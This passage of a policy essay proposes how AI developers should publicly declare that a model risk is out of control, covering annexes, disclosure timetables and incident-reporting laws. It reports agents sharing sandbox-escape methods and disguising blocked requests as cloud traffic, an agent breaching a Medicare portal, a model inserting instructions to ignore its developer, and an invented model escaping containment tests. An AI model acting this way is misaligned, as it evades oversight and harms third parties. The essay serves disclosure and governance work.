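| Whether the problem is getting worse | Changes in safeguards since the last report | Trends in use only |
| What has stopped and what runs | Reasons for continuing | Current and expected uses |
| Help needed | No | Not on the list |
| Dissent within the firm | No, but outside reviewers publish their disagreements | Not on the list |
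| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Not on the list |
| Next update | Within three to six months | Not on the list |
| Condition for withdrawal | No | Not on the list |

Both documents understandably omit the request for help, the dissent and the way out, since they are meant for ordinary times, when nobody outside the company has to act on what they read. The item closest to a declaration in the 2024 proposal is a description of developers' internal safety procedures, including circumstances in which these were "not effective or were not adopted".

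A declaration should leave out the Risk Report's argument that the benefits justify the risks. The company is entitled to make that argument, but in a one-page declaration it would distract readers from the warning.

### Details that help attackers

If a company announces that its filters are failing, people who want to misuse the model have a reason to try that day. Thieves may also learn from the announcement which internal model is worth stealing. The company should therefore restrict access and tighten security around the weights before it publishes. This should take hours. If it takes weeks, the delay is a further problem that the company should disclose.

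Some facts that sound sensitive are of little use to attackers. Anybody with an account can send a public model a few hundred requests and estimate how often its filters fail, so withholding that rate mostly keeps honest readers ignorant. Publishing the specific prompts that get through is much more dangerous, because it saves attackers the work of finding them.

A declaration in two parts can deal with most of this. The short public text covers all eleven items. A confidential annex, for the government and others who can act on it, adds details that would help an attacker if published: the method a model used to escape, the location of poorly protected weights, unrepaired flaws in other companies' software, or the steps of a dangerous experiment. The annex may add detail to an item in the public text but must not replace it.

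Without that last rule, a developer could move most of the public text into the annex. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, compared several developers' policies and found that Google DeepMind reserves some disclosures for governments or other organisations when a model poses a material public-safety risk that the company has not mitigated. A declaration is due in roughly the same situation.

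A developer can more easily disclose details when attackers have no system to use them against. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail how a Claude model helped find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

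Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder choice in December. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Their disclosure is a good test of the two-part form because they reported the weaknesses to the US government and gave the public five paragraphs without the details. It wasn't a declaration of lost control, since the flaws were in mathematics that everyone relies on, not in either company's safeguards.

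The government had spoken first, on December 2, when the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators to remove several common encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

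People guessed at what the NSA had left out. The next day, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed to the agency a claim it had not made. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the experts' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the companies might have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of encryption, without a quantum computer. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

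The companies' statement was better than what came before. They wrote plainly that the weaknesses existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They told readers what to do, and said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They also admitted they were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery, so readers at least knew what was missing.

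OpenAI and Anthropic left out much that would not have helped an attacker. Their statement has no named signatory, no outside reviewer and no date for further news. They wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which could mean that people are safe for a month or for ten years. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws merely weaken the affected encryption or break it completely.

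Whether they should have named the algorithms depends on how much faster defenders could then have replaced them. In an invented example, attackers who know only that a flaw exists have a 2% chance of finding it each month, while attackers who know where to look have a 10% chance. If the algorithms aren't named and defenders need 12 months to replace everything, attackers have a 22% chance of finding the flaw first (1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>). If naming the algorithms let defenders finish in two months, that chance would fall to 19% (1 − 0.90<sup>2</sup>). If defenders still needed six months, it would rise to 47%.

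Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is affected, and they still expect to need until some time in the first half of 2027. Most organisations would probably be slower. Withholding the names therefore seems defensible, although Valsorda's reasoning suggests that the NSA's advice had already given attackers a hint. Anyone writing a public text should check what readers can infer from its instructions.

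Withholding the dates is harder to defend. The companies claim they told the government "promptly", and the dates would let outsiders check that. An exact date might reveal which model made the discovery, but giving only the month would probably avoid this.

Two days before the joint statement, Knodel argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She was mainly thinking of Anthropic's separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. That research turned out not to threaten any system in use. Her advice suits a finding that experts haven't yet checked. It was less helpful once the government had told operators to hurry, because the lack of an explanation then became news.

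The split should usually be easier for a declaration about an AI model than for one about encryption. Only the developer can repair the model's safeguards, so most readers have no use for the technical details, whereas millions of organisations have to replace their own encryption. If the model is stolen, though, other organisations may have to defend themselves against it and need to know what it can do.

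### Checking that secrecy does not hide bad news

A company could put everything alarming in the annex and publish a calm summary. To prevent this, the published declaration should list the subject of each omission and the reason for it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and adds that there may be other reasons. In a declaration, a company could put commercial secrets in the annex, but it should not be able to leave out any of the eleven items to protect those secrets.

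An independent reviewer should read both the public text and the annex, and publish an opinion with the declaration or soon afterwards. One sentence might be enough: "We have read the annex, and it contains nothing that makes the public text misleading." Every declaration should require such an opinion, so that readers can see when a reviewer has refused to give one.

Outside experts can do this quickly, as they did with the lattice research. Anthropic sent its findings to several members of the review group on November 16 and published them on November 30, the same day CIRG released its assessment. CIRG explained that Anthropic's attack would need vastly more computing power than the best earlier attacks on the current standards, which were already far from feasible. No comparable group has published an assessment of the undisclosed weaknesses. Soghoian's understanding is that the experts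 who know about them are sworn to secrecy.

A company can demonstrate some claims without revealing its method. If it claims it can break a signature scheme, an outsider can make up a message and ask the company to forge a signature on it. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

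Demonstrations work much better for bad news than for good news. A company can prove that its model can escape by letting an assessor watch it escape, but it can't demonstrate that a flaw is "not an immediate threat", because there may be a faster attack that it didn't show. To check a reassurance, readers need an assessor who is free to choose what to examine.

The company can also publish a fingerprint of the annex, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the text. Changing even a comma in the text would give a completely different string, so when the annex is released, anyone can check that it is what the company originally wrote. The company should add some random characters to the annex before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can use the fingerprint to test guesses about the contents. The fingerprint prevents the company from rewriting the annex later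 without being noticed, but it doesn't prove that the annex was true.

Finally, the annex needs a release date. A year might be reasonable, with extensions only if the independent reader agrees that the details are still dangerous.

### A specimen

The developer in this example, Merrow AI, is invented, as are its models and staff.

> Declaration by Merrow AI, March 9, 2027, 16:00 UTC
>
> We can no longer keep the risk that Merrow 7 escapes and attacks outside computers within our published limit.
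>
> Merrow 7 is an internal model. Our framework (version 4, January 2027) allows one escape per 1,000 containment tests. Merrow 7 escaped in 60 of 4,000, or 1.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the model may recognise tests. The problem is getting worse: January's version escaped in 20 of 4,000. Our public model, Merrow 6, never escaped in 4,000.
>
> We have stopped training Merrow 7 and disconnected it from the internet. Forty engineers still use it, offline, to repair the containment software.
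>
> We need outside specialists to attack the repaired system, and ask other developers to test for the method in the confidential annex.
>
> Two of our seven safety reviewers wanted every copy switched off.
>
> We will publish an update on March 12 at 16:00 UTC, or sooner if anything here changes. We will withdraw this declaration when an outside assessor counts no more than four escapes in 10,000 new tests.
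>
> Ingrid Falk, chief executive; Paul Whitcombe, head of safety

The independent reader's opinion, the list of omissions and the fingerprint of the annex would follow the signatures.

Merrow is unlikely to pass the test for withdrawal unless the true escape rate is well below the limit. If the rate were exactly at the limit, 10,000 tests would produce ten escapes on average, and would produce the four or fewer needed to pass only about 3% of the time. If the repair had reduced the rate to one in 5,000, Merrow would pass about 95% of the time.

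Readers may well side with the two reviewers, since Merrow is letting a model that escapes help to repair its own containment. They can object to this only because the company told them about it. A more cautious communications department might have published the following text instead:

> Safety is central to our work at Merrow AI. During routine testing, we found that containment for some of our most advanced research systems could be stronger. As a precaution, we have changed some of our activities while we add safeguards. There is no evidence of harm to customers. We are working with partners and experts, and our leaders are united in their commitment to responsible development. We will share more when appropriate.

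Every sentence in it could be true.

| Line in the vague version | What readers no longer learn |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | That the company has lost control of a risk, which was the first sentence of the specimen |
| "identified opportunities to strengthen containment" | That the model escaped 60 times, 15 times as often as the limit allows, and that the rate has tripled since January |
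| "some of our most advanced research systems" | That the problem is in Merrow 7, and that the public model passed the same tests |
| "adjusted certain activities" | That training has stopped, but forty engineers still use the model |
| "no evidence of harm to customers" | That customers never had access to Merrow 7, and that the danger is to other people's computers |
| "working closely with partners and experts" | That Merrow still needs specialists, and that other developers should test their own models |
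| "our leadership team is united" | That two of the seven safety reviewers, who may not belong to the leadership team, wanted every copy switched off |
| "We will share more when appropriate" | When to expect an update, and what Merrow must show before it can say that the danger has passed |
| No names at the end | Who is responsible for the statement |

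## Who should be told, and how soon

The Merrow specimen reaches everyone at the same moment, 16:00 UTC on March 9. A real declaration should reach some people before others. If a model has got into a hospital's network, the hospital can start shutting it out within minutes, while most people who read about it in the news can do nothing about it that day.

### Three late notices

From May 24, 2026, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they posted roughly 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names. The agents passed each other answers to timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They also shared ways to escape their test environments, including one that disguised blocked requests as ordinary traffic to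 Microsoft's cloud. When a moderator started deleting the posts in June, backup pages appeared.

Somebody on OpenAI's network was browsing the wiki by June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI first publicly acknowledged the episode on September 5, 76 days later and one day after outside researchers published their findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

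OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in technical documents. That explanation may be sincere, but the practice meant other developers did not hear in June that agents were trading escape methods. Earlier notice might have prompted Anthropic to search its own records sooner.

The second case began on June 19, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the Australians that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released. The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days.

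| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days at most | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days at least | OpenAI's security team knew, but Australia did not |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 days | The agency that runs Medicare had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not know |

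A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an event, so it could have shortened only the middle period, between OpenAI discovering the breach and reporting it. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to discover the breach sooner. Australia was partly at fault for the last period, because staff didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, but OpenAI had sent it to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

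Anthropic's case was much smaller. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), and published a report two days after that. The report also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

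The tip ended up in spam, and nobody would call it a catastrophic risk. But a detective might have spent days on it, and only Anthropic could have warned the police that it was false. When Anthropic did disclose this, it was right to tell the police before the public.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the state rewrote to resemble California's law; the amended text is in *S. 8828*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

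The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. OpenAI has signed the whole code and Meta has refused to sign, but the Act binds both.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; or a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
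| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
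| Publicity | Confidential, with an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Confidential, with an anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Reports do not go to the public |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline is the better of the two American ones because it is shorter and its start is harder to dispute. A Californian developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers agree that there was one. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

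Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under either state law, and only if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web.

Congress could override both state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress had apparently passed neither by early December 2026, so the state laws still stood.

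Both states may also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is about as strict as their own or stricter, though New York would still want a copy of every report. A federal law that cancelled the states' deadlines without setting any would be a worse outcome.

### Loss of control without an incident

If Merrow AI were a large Californian company, it would not have to report its model's escapes as an incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The escapes hurt nobody, and even if the model had used deception, that would not make them reportable, because the tests were designed to provoke escapes.

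If thieves copied the weights of Merrow's most dangerous model, the theft could be a general emergency on the draft scale for AI developers, but neither state law would treat it as an incident until someone had died or been injured as a result. The EU's code is better here because it gives signatories five days to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone has used them.

The state laws come closest to covering a warning sign in their clause on deception, which requires no harm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a possible example. A model in OpenAI's Astra family wrote summaries of its own work to refer to later, and OpenAI found 27 in which the model had inserted instructions to ignore messages from the developer. The agents that disguised their blocked requests as normal traffic might be another example. In both cases OpenAI would be the first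 to judge whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it could defend either answer. The clause also doesn't cover a filter that stops working, because that involves no deception.

Some less prominent duties might still lead to disclosure. In both states, a large developer must send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. If Merrow had formally assessed its internal model and found the risk over the limit, the next summary would have to include that finding. But the summary might not be due for three months, and the schedule can be changed. California lets the developer set a different "reasonable schedule" itself, while New York's office has to agree to one. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has actually made.

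Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Merrow could therefore keep its finding to itself, but it could not keep saying that the risk was under control. It also could not raise its limit in secret, because a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

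The EU's code comes closest to imposing a duty to declare. Signatories give the AI Office a confidential report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. If they have reasonable grounds to believe this justification no longer holds, they must update the report, even if nothing has happened. This trigger is close to the evidence standard. But the code allows a "reasonable" time for the update and doesn't require a prompt public statement. The reports are also for models on the European market, so a model like Merrow's that only staff use would probably not have one.

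None of these laws, then, requires a developer to promptly tell the public that it has lost control of a risk. The state laws also set a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does. They count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of victims, and the company's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, acknowledges that the definitions may differ. A model that could kill 500 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws without coming near any limit in OpenAI's main framework. Developers should also set a limit based on the legal definition, so they can tell when they have exceeded it.

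### OpenAI's disclosure process

On September 16, 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin explain that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

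OpenAI's procedure goes further than the law in some ways. Six business days is usually eight calendar days, about half of what California allows, and the report goes to the public. The procedure also covers misbehaviour that has harmed nobody, and OpenAI says it favours openness even when it isn't sure how significant a case is. If the procedure had existed on June 21, and an employee had flagged the wiki that day as needing a minor investigation, the public would have heard about it by July 8, about a week before Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

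But the wiki belonged to somebody else, and complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track, with no comparable limit. OpenAI may issue a first notice before such an investigation ends, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. Taking longer over these cases is reasonable, since the third party may need time to repair its systems before the public learns of a weakness. The exception is still awkward, because the third party is the one group that certainly needs to know. The Medicare breach wasn't among the six cases OpenAI disclosed with the new procedure, even though the company had emailed Australia about it a week earlier.

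OpenAI could fix most of this fairly easily by keeping the longer investigation but setting a deadline of a day or two for telling the third party, and publishing the date it did so.

The procedure is also designed for reporting incidents. An employee can flag an agent that searched for leaked passwords, but an employee who doubts that the company's monitoring works at all may have no incident to report. OpenAI could close this gap by letting staff flag safeguards they doubt, as well as incidents.

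Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, so OpenAI was acting voluntarily. The Next Web objects that the company had already signed such a framework in Europe. But it concedes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the European framework's categories, so Chen has a point about misbehaviour without measurable harm.

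### Who can use the news

A declaration should go first to the people who can reduce the danger soonest, and a company's own board is the easiest of these to reach. The board can stop a training run, pay for repairs or replace the chief executive. It can also delay the declaration for a week while it asks lawyers whether the company has to disclose anything, so the officers who sign the declaration should inform the board without asking its permission.

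A national regulator can send experts, check whether other developers have the same problem and, if it has the power, order changes. In the United States, the news might first reach California's Office of Emergency Services, which can't do much of this. SB 53 lets the office review incident reports and pass them on, for example to the governor or the federal government, but doesn't give it the power to stop a model. Forwarding reports takes time, as Australia found. Each government should have one contact point staffed at all hours, as the American nuclear regulator has had since Three Mile Island.

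Security agencies are better placed than the regulator to look for thieves or warn power grid operators. They may also want a dangerous model for their own purposes, and they tend to keep things secret. If a theft, a foreign government or critical infrastructure is involved, a developer should tell them at the same time as the regulator, but they should not be the only officials who know.

People whose systems a model has entered can change passwords, fix the vulnerability and search their records, so they should be told as early as the government is. Whoever tells them should confirm that the message arrived. Sending an email and waiting, as OpenAI did with Medicare, is not enough. If the model hasn't attacked anyone yet, the people who need to be told this early may be a very small group. It would include the cloud provider whose computers the model runs on, and perhaps a hospital that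 depends on the model and needs time to switch to something else.

Rival developers' models may have the same flaw, and only those developers can check for it. Telling them is uncomfortable, since they could use the news to win customers. A developer can limit the damage by giving rivals the technical details and leaving out anything about sales or release plans, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

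Customers and investors should generally hear at the same time as the public. Telling customers first can create problems, as it did for Intel in 2017. After researchers found two serious flaws in its processors, Spectre and Meltdown, Intel told a small group of customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, so that they could prepare repairs. That was a sensible reason, but it gave a foreign company months of warning that the US government didn't get. American agencies learned of the flaws only when the news came out in January 2018. Telling some investors before others would be unfair, and American securities rules already restrict listed companies from giving market-moving news to selected shareholders first.

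The public can't repair a model, but it can check whether anyone is acting, which none of the others can be relied on to do. Journalists can ask the regulator what it has done, and researchers can test the company's public models. Telling the public could cause panic and tip off attackers, but both risks are smaller once the company has restricted access and the government has had time to prepare a response.

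The timetable below is for a control emergency, the class on the draft scale at which a declaration becomes compulsory. The figures are placeholders.

| Time after the trigger | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The board | The finding, for information |
| 4 hours | The national regulator; security agencies if they have a role; anyone whose systems the model has entered, in any country | The public text, and the parts of the confidential annex that they need |
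| 24 hours | Other frontier developers, if they might have the same flaw | Technical details only |
| 71 hours | Foreign governments that have not yet heard | The public text |
| 72 hours | The public, customers and investors | The public text |

The deadline starts to run when the evidence meets a trigger, even if executives still disagree about what the evidence means. Otherwise a company could spend weeks debating before the deadline started to run. In a general emergency, such as the theft of a model at the highest danger threshold, 72 hours would be far too long, and the company should tell everyone as soon as it can.

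### Should the government hear before the public?

The reasons for telling the government first are mostly practical. The government can guard a data centre or warn hospitals, and these measures work better if attackers don't yet know that there is an opening. Officials also need time to work out what to tell people. The Australian documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. In December, the NSA's unexplained advice about encryption set off days of speculation, and a few hours spent preparing a joint explanation could have prevented much of it.

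The case against reporting privately to the government is that it may never pass the news on. It buys AI for its armed forces and wants its own companies to stay ahead of China's, so it has reasons to keep the news quiet. It might also punish the developer, as Anthropic thought it had in June, and the developer would have no public record to defend itself with. The state laws never require anyone to publish an individual incident report, so a developer could report everything on time and the public might see only an anonymised line in a yearly summary.

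AT&T's experience in 2024 supports both sides. In April, the company learned that hackers had copied records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers. A 2023 securities rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a serious cyberattack, but allowed the Justice Department to grant a delay for national security or public safety. The department granted two delays, and AT&T told the public on July 12. By then the authorities had made at least one arrest, so the secrecy may well have helped. But for almost three months, tens of millions of customers did not know that criminals had records of whom they had called and texted.

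Giving the government a short head start with a fixed end seems the best compromise. In the timetable above, it would have 68 hours, and the company would then publish automatically unless the government objected. The government could ask the company to put more of the technical detail in the annex. It could delay the declaration itself only if publishing would directly endanger people, for example by alerting a thief who doesn't yet know that the police are close. The delay would require a written order from a named official and could last no more than a week. The company would publish the order afterwards.

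A determined government could avoid these limits by declaring the whole matter secret. No timetable can prevent that, but a missing signature on the officers' regular statement would at least give outsiders a hint.

### Notice across borders

Australia heard about the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to tell it. Neither American state law requires a developer to notify a foreign government, and the EU's rules require reports to European authorities, not Australian ones. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But if every country had its own law, a developer would have to file dozens of reports during the hours when it most needs to be fixing the problem. It would be more efficient for the developer to notify its own government and anyone directly affected, and for governments to tell each other, as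 the nuclear notification convention requires after an accident that could affect other countries.

Most governments aren't ready to receive such a warning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), prepared for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using information public by August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The gaps were particularly clear in exchanging risk information across borders and practising for emergencies. The study might have missed confidential arrangements, and the 24 countries aren't a representative sample. But a country with no official responsible for receiving a warning is likely to handle one much as Australia did.

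The United States and China, the most important pair of countries, have made a start. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, how soon it must report one, or whether a developer's loss of control would qualify before any harm occurred.

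The channel could be valuable even if the two governments share little else. If an American model escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, the intrusion would look much like an attack by American spies, and China might retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war.

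A channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. The AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff on both sides used it for routine matters and tested it every month.

Even if China answered, it might not believe the message, because a government whose spies had been caught could also blame a runaway model. The message would be more convincing if it came with logs that showed what the model had done and how to recognise its traffic. It would be more convincing still if the United States sent it before China had noticed any intrusion, because spies who are still undetected have little to gain from drawing attention to themselves.

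## What the declaration should set in motion

Some responses to a declaration should be automatic, as an evacuation can be when a nuclear plant's operator declares a general emergency. Others should be discretionary because they may not suit every case.

A nervous executive can't delay an automatic response, and neither can a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead. But an automatic response is also the same whatever the circumstances, so it should be right in nearly every case and easy to reverse in the rest. By that standard, saving the logs can be automatic but closing the company can't.

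| | Automatic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the affected training and use, restrict staff access, secure the weights, keep the evidence | Withdraw other models, delete the affected one |
| Government | Send inspectors within a day, decide within three days whether to order more | Order a wider halt, take charge of the model |
| Rivals | Test for the same flaw and report the result | Lend experts, pause their own work |

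### The developer's first hours

Developers can usually stop a training run without losing much work, because they regularly save copies of the model as it trains and can resume from the latest one. They still pay for the idle computers. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI would still decide at the time whether the risk was unacceptable, a decision that an automatic halt would remove.

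Stopping only public release may leave most of the danger in place. Customers use a model through filters, and the company can close their accounts. Employees may use it with fewer restrictions and let it run code on the systems that train its successor. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A halt on releases could increase the risk if the company gave the spare computers to its internal agents.

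The company should therefore cut the named model off from the internet, cancel its passwords and let only listed staff use it. In August, OpenAI tightened test environments, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Before switching a model off, the company needs to check what depends on it. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for security threats and misbehaving models. A company that shut down the model behind such a system would also stop the search for threats and other misbehaving models. An older model should first take over the monitoring and serve customers that can't go without, such as hospitals.

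To secure the model, the company should first list every copy of its weights, including those at cloud providers. Deleting them all would be the surest protection against theft, but then nobody could rerun the test that failed. The company could instead keep one encrypted copy offline and give an outside assessor half of the key, so that neither could open it alone. The company should also save logs, test results and staff messages about the problem where the model can't alter them. If OpenAI hadn't kept its records, it couldn't have worked out that its newer monitors would have caught the Hugging Face breach.

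### Authority and skill in government

Inspectors should first check that the company has stopped what it says it has stopped, partly by examining records of how its computers are being used. Security agencies can look for stolen copies of its models, and government experts can test the repaired safeguards by attacking them. If the company's own measures are too weak, somebody needs the power to order stronger ones.

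In the United States, no agency clearly has the power to stop a training run because it is dangerous. The Commerce Department used an export control order to get Fable 5 switched off in June, but such orders are poorly suited to a model used only by an American company's American staff. Other federal measures mostly rely on cooperation. A June executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). When the White House announced another order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

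Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the government's new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). These auditors could help when a company declares that it no longer controls its risk, if their contracts let them speak to the government.

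Much of the federal government's technical skill is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the June draft would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. By comparison, Anthropic took in about $100 million every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

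The European Commission has clearer authority. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk and restrict the model's sale in Europe. These powers are of little use against a model that a Californian company has never offered to Europeans.

Several American bills would fill the gap, though Congress had apparently passed none of them by early December 2026:

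| Bill | Who could act | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | Order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act (December) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse a model the approval it needs before release |
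| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue emergency orders to halt, and block the release of dangerous models |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers need this ability because an order to stop achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out.

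The FRONTIER Act's most useful feature for a declaration is that it covers internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). Commerce could base much of its written finding on the company's own statement. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three recent bills. Its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The power to order a halt would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The government might therefore be able to stop a model well before it had evaluators to advise it on when to do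 so.

### How banking law handles a failing bank

EU banking law already connects a declaration to a fixed process. Article 81 of Directive 2014/59/EU requires a bank's managers to notify their supervisor if they consider the bank failing or likely to fail. A bank meets this condition if, for example, it can't pay its debts or soon won't be able to. The supervisor then informs the resolution authority, the agency that deals with failing banks.

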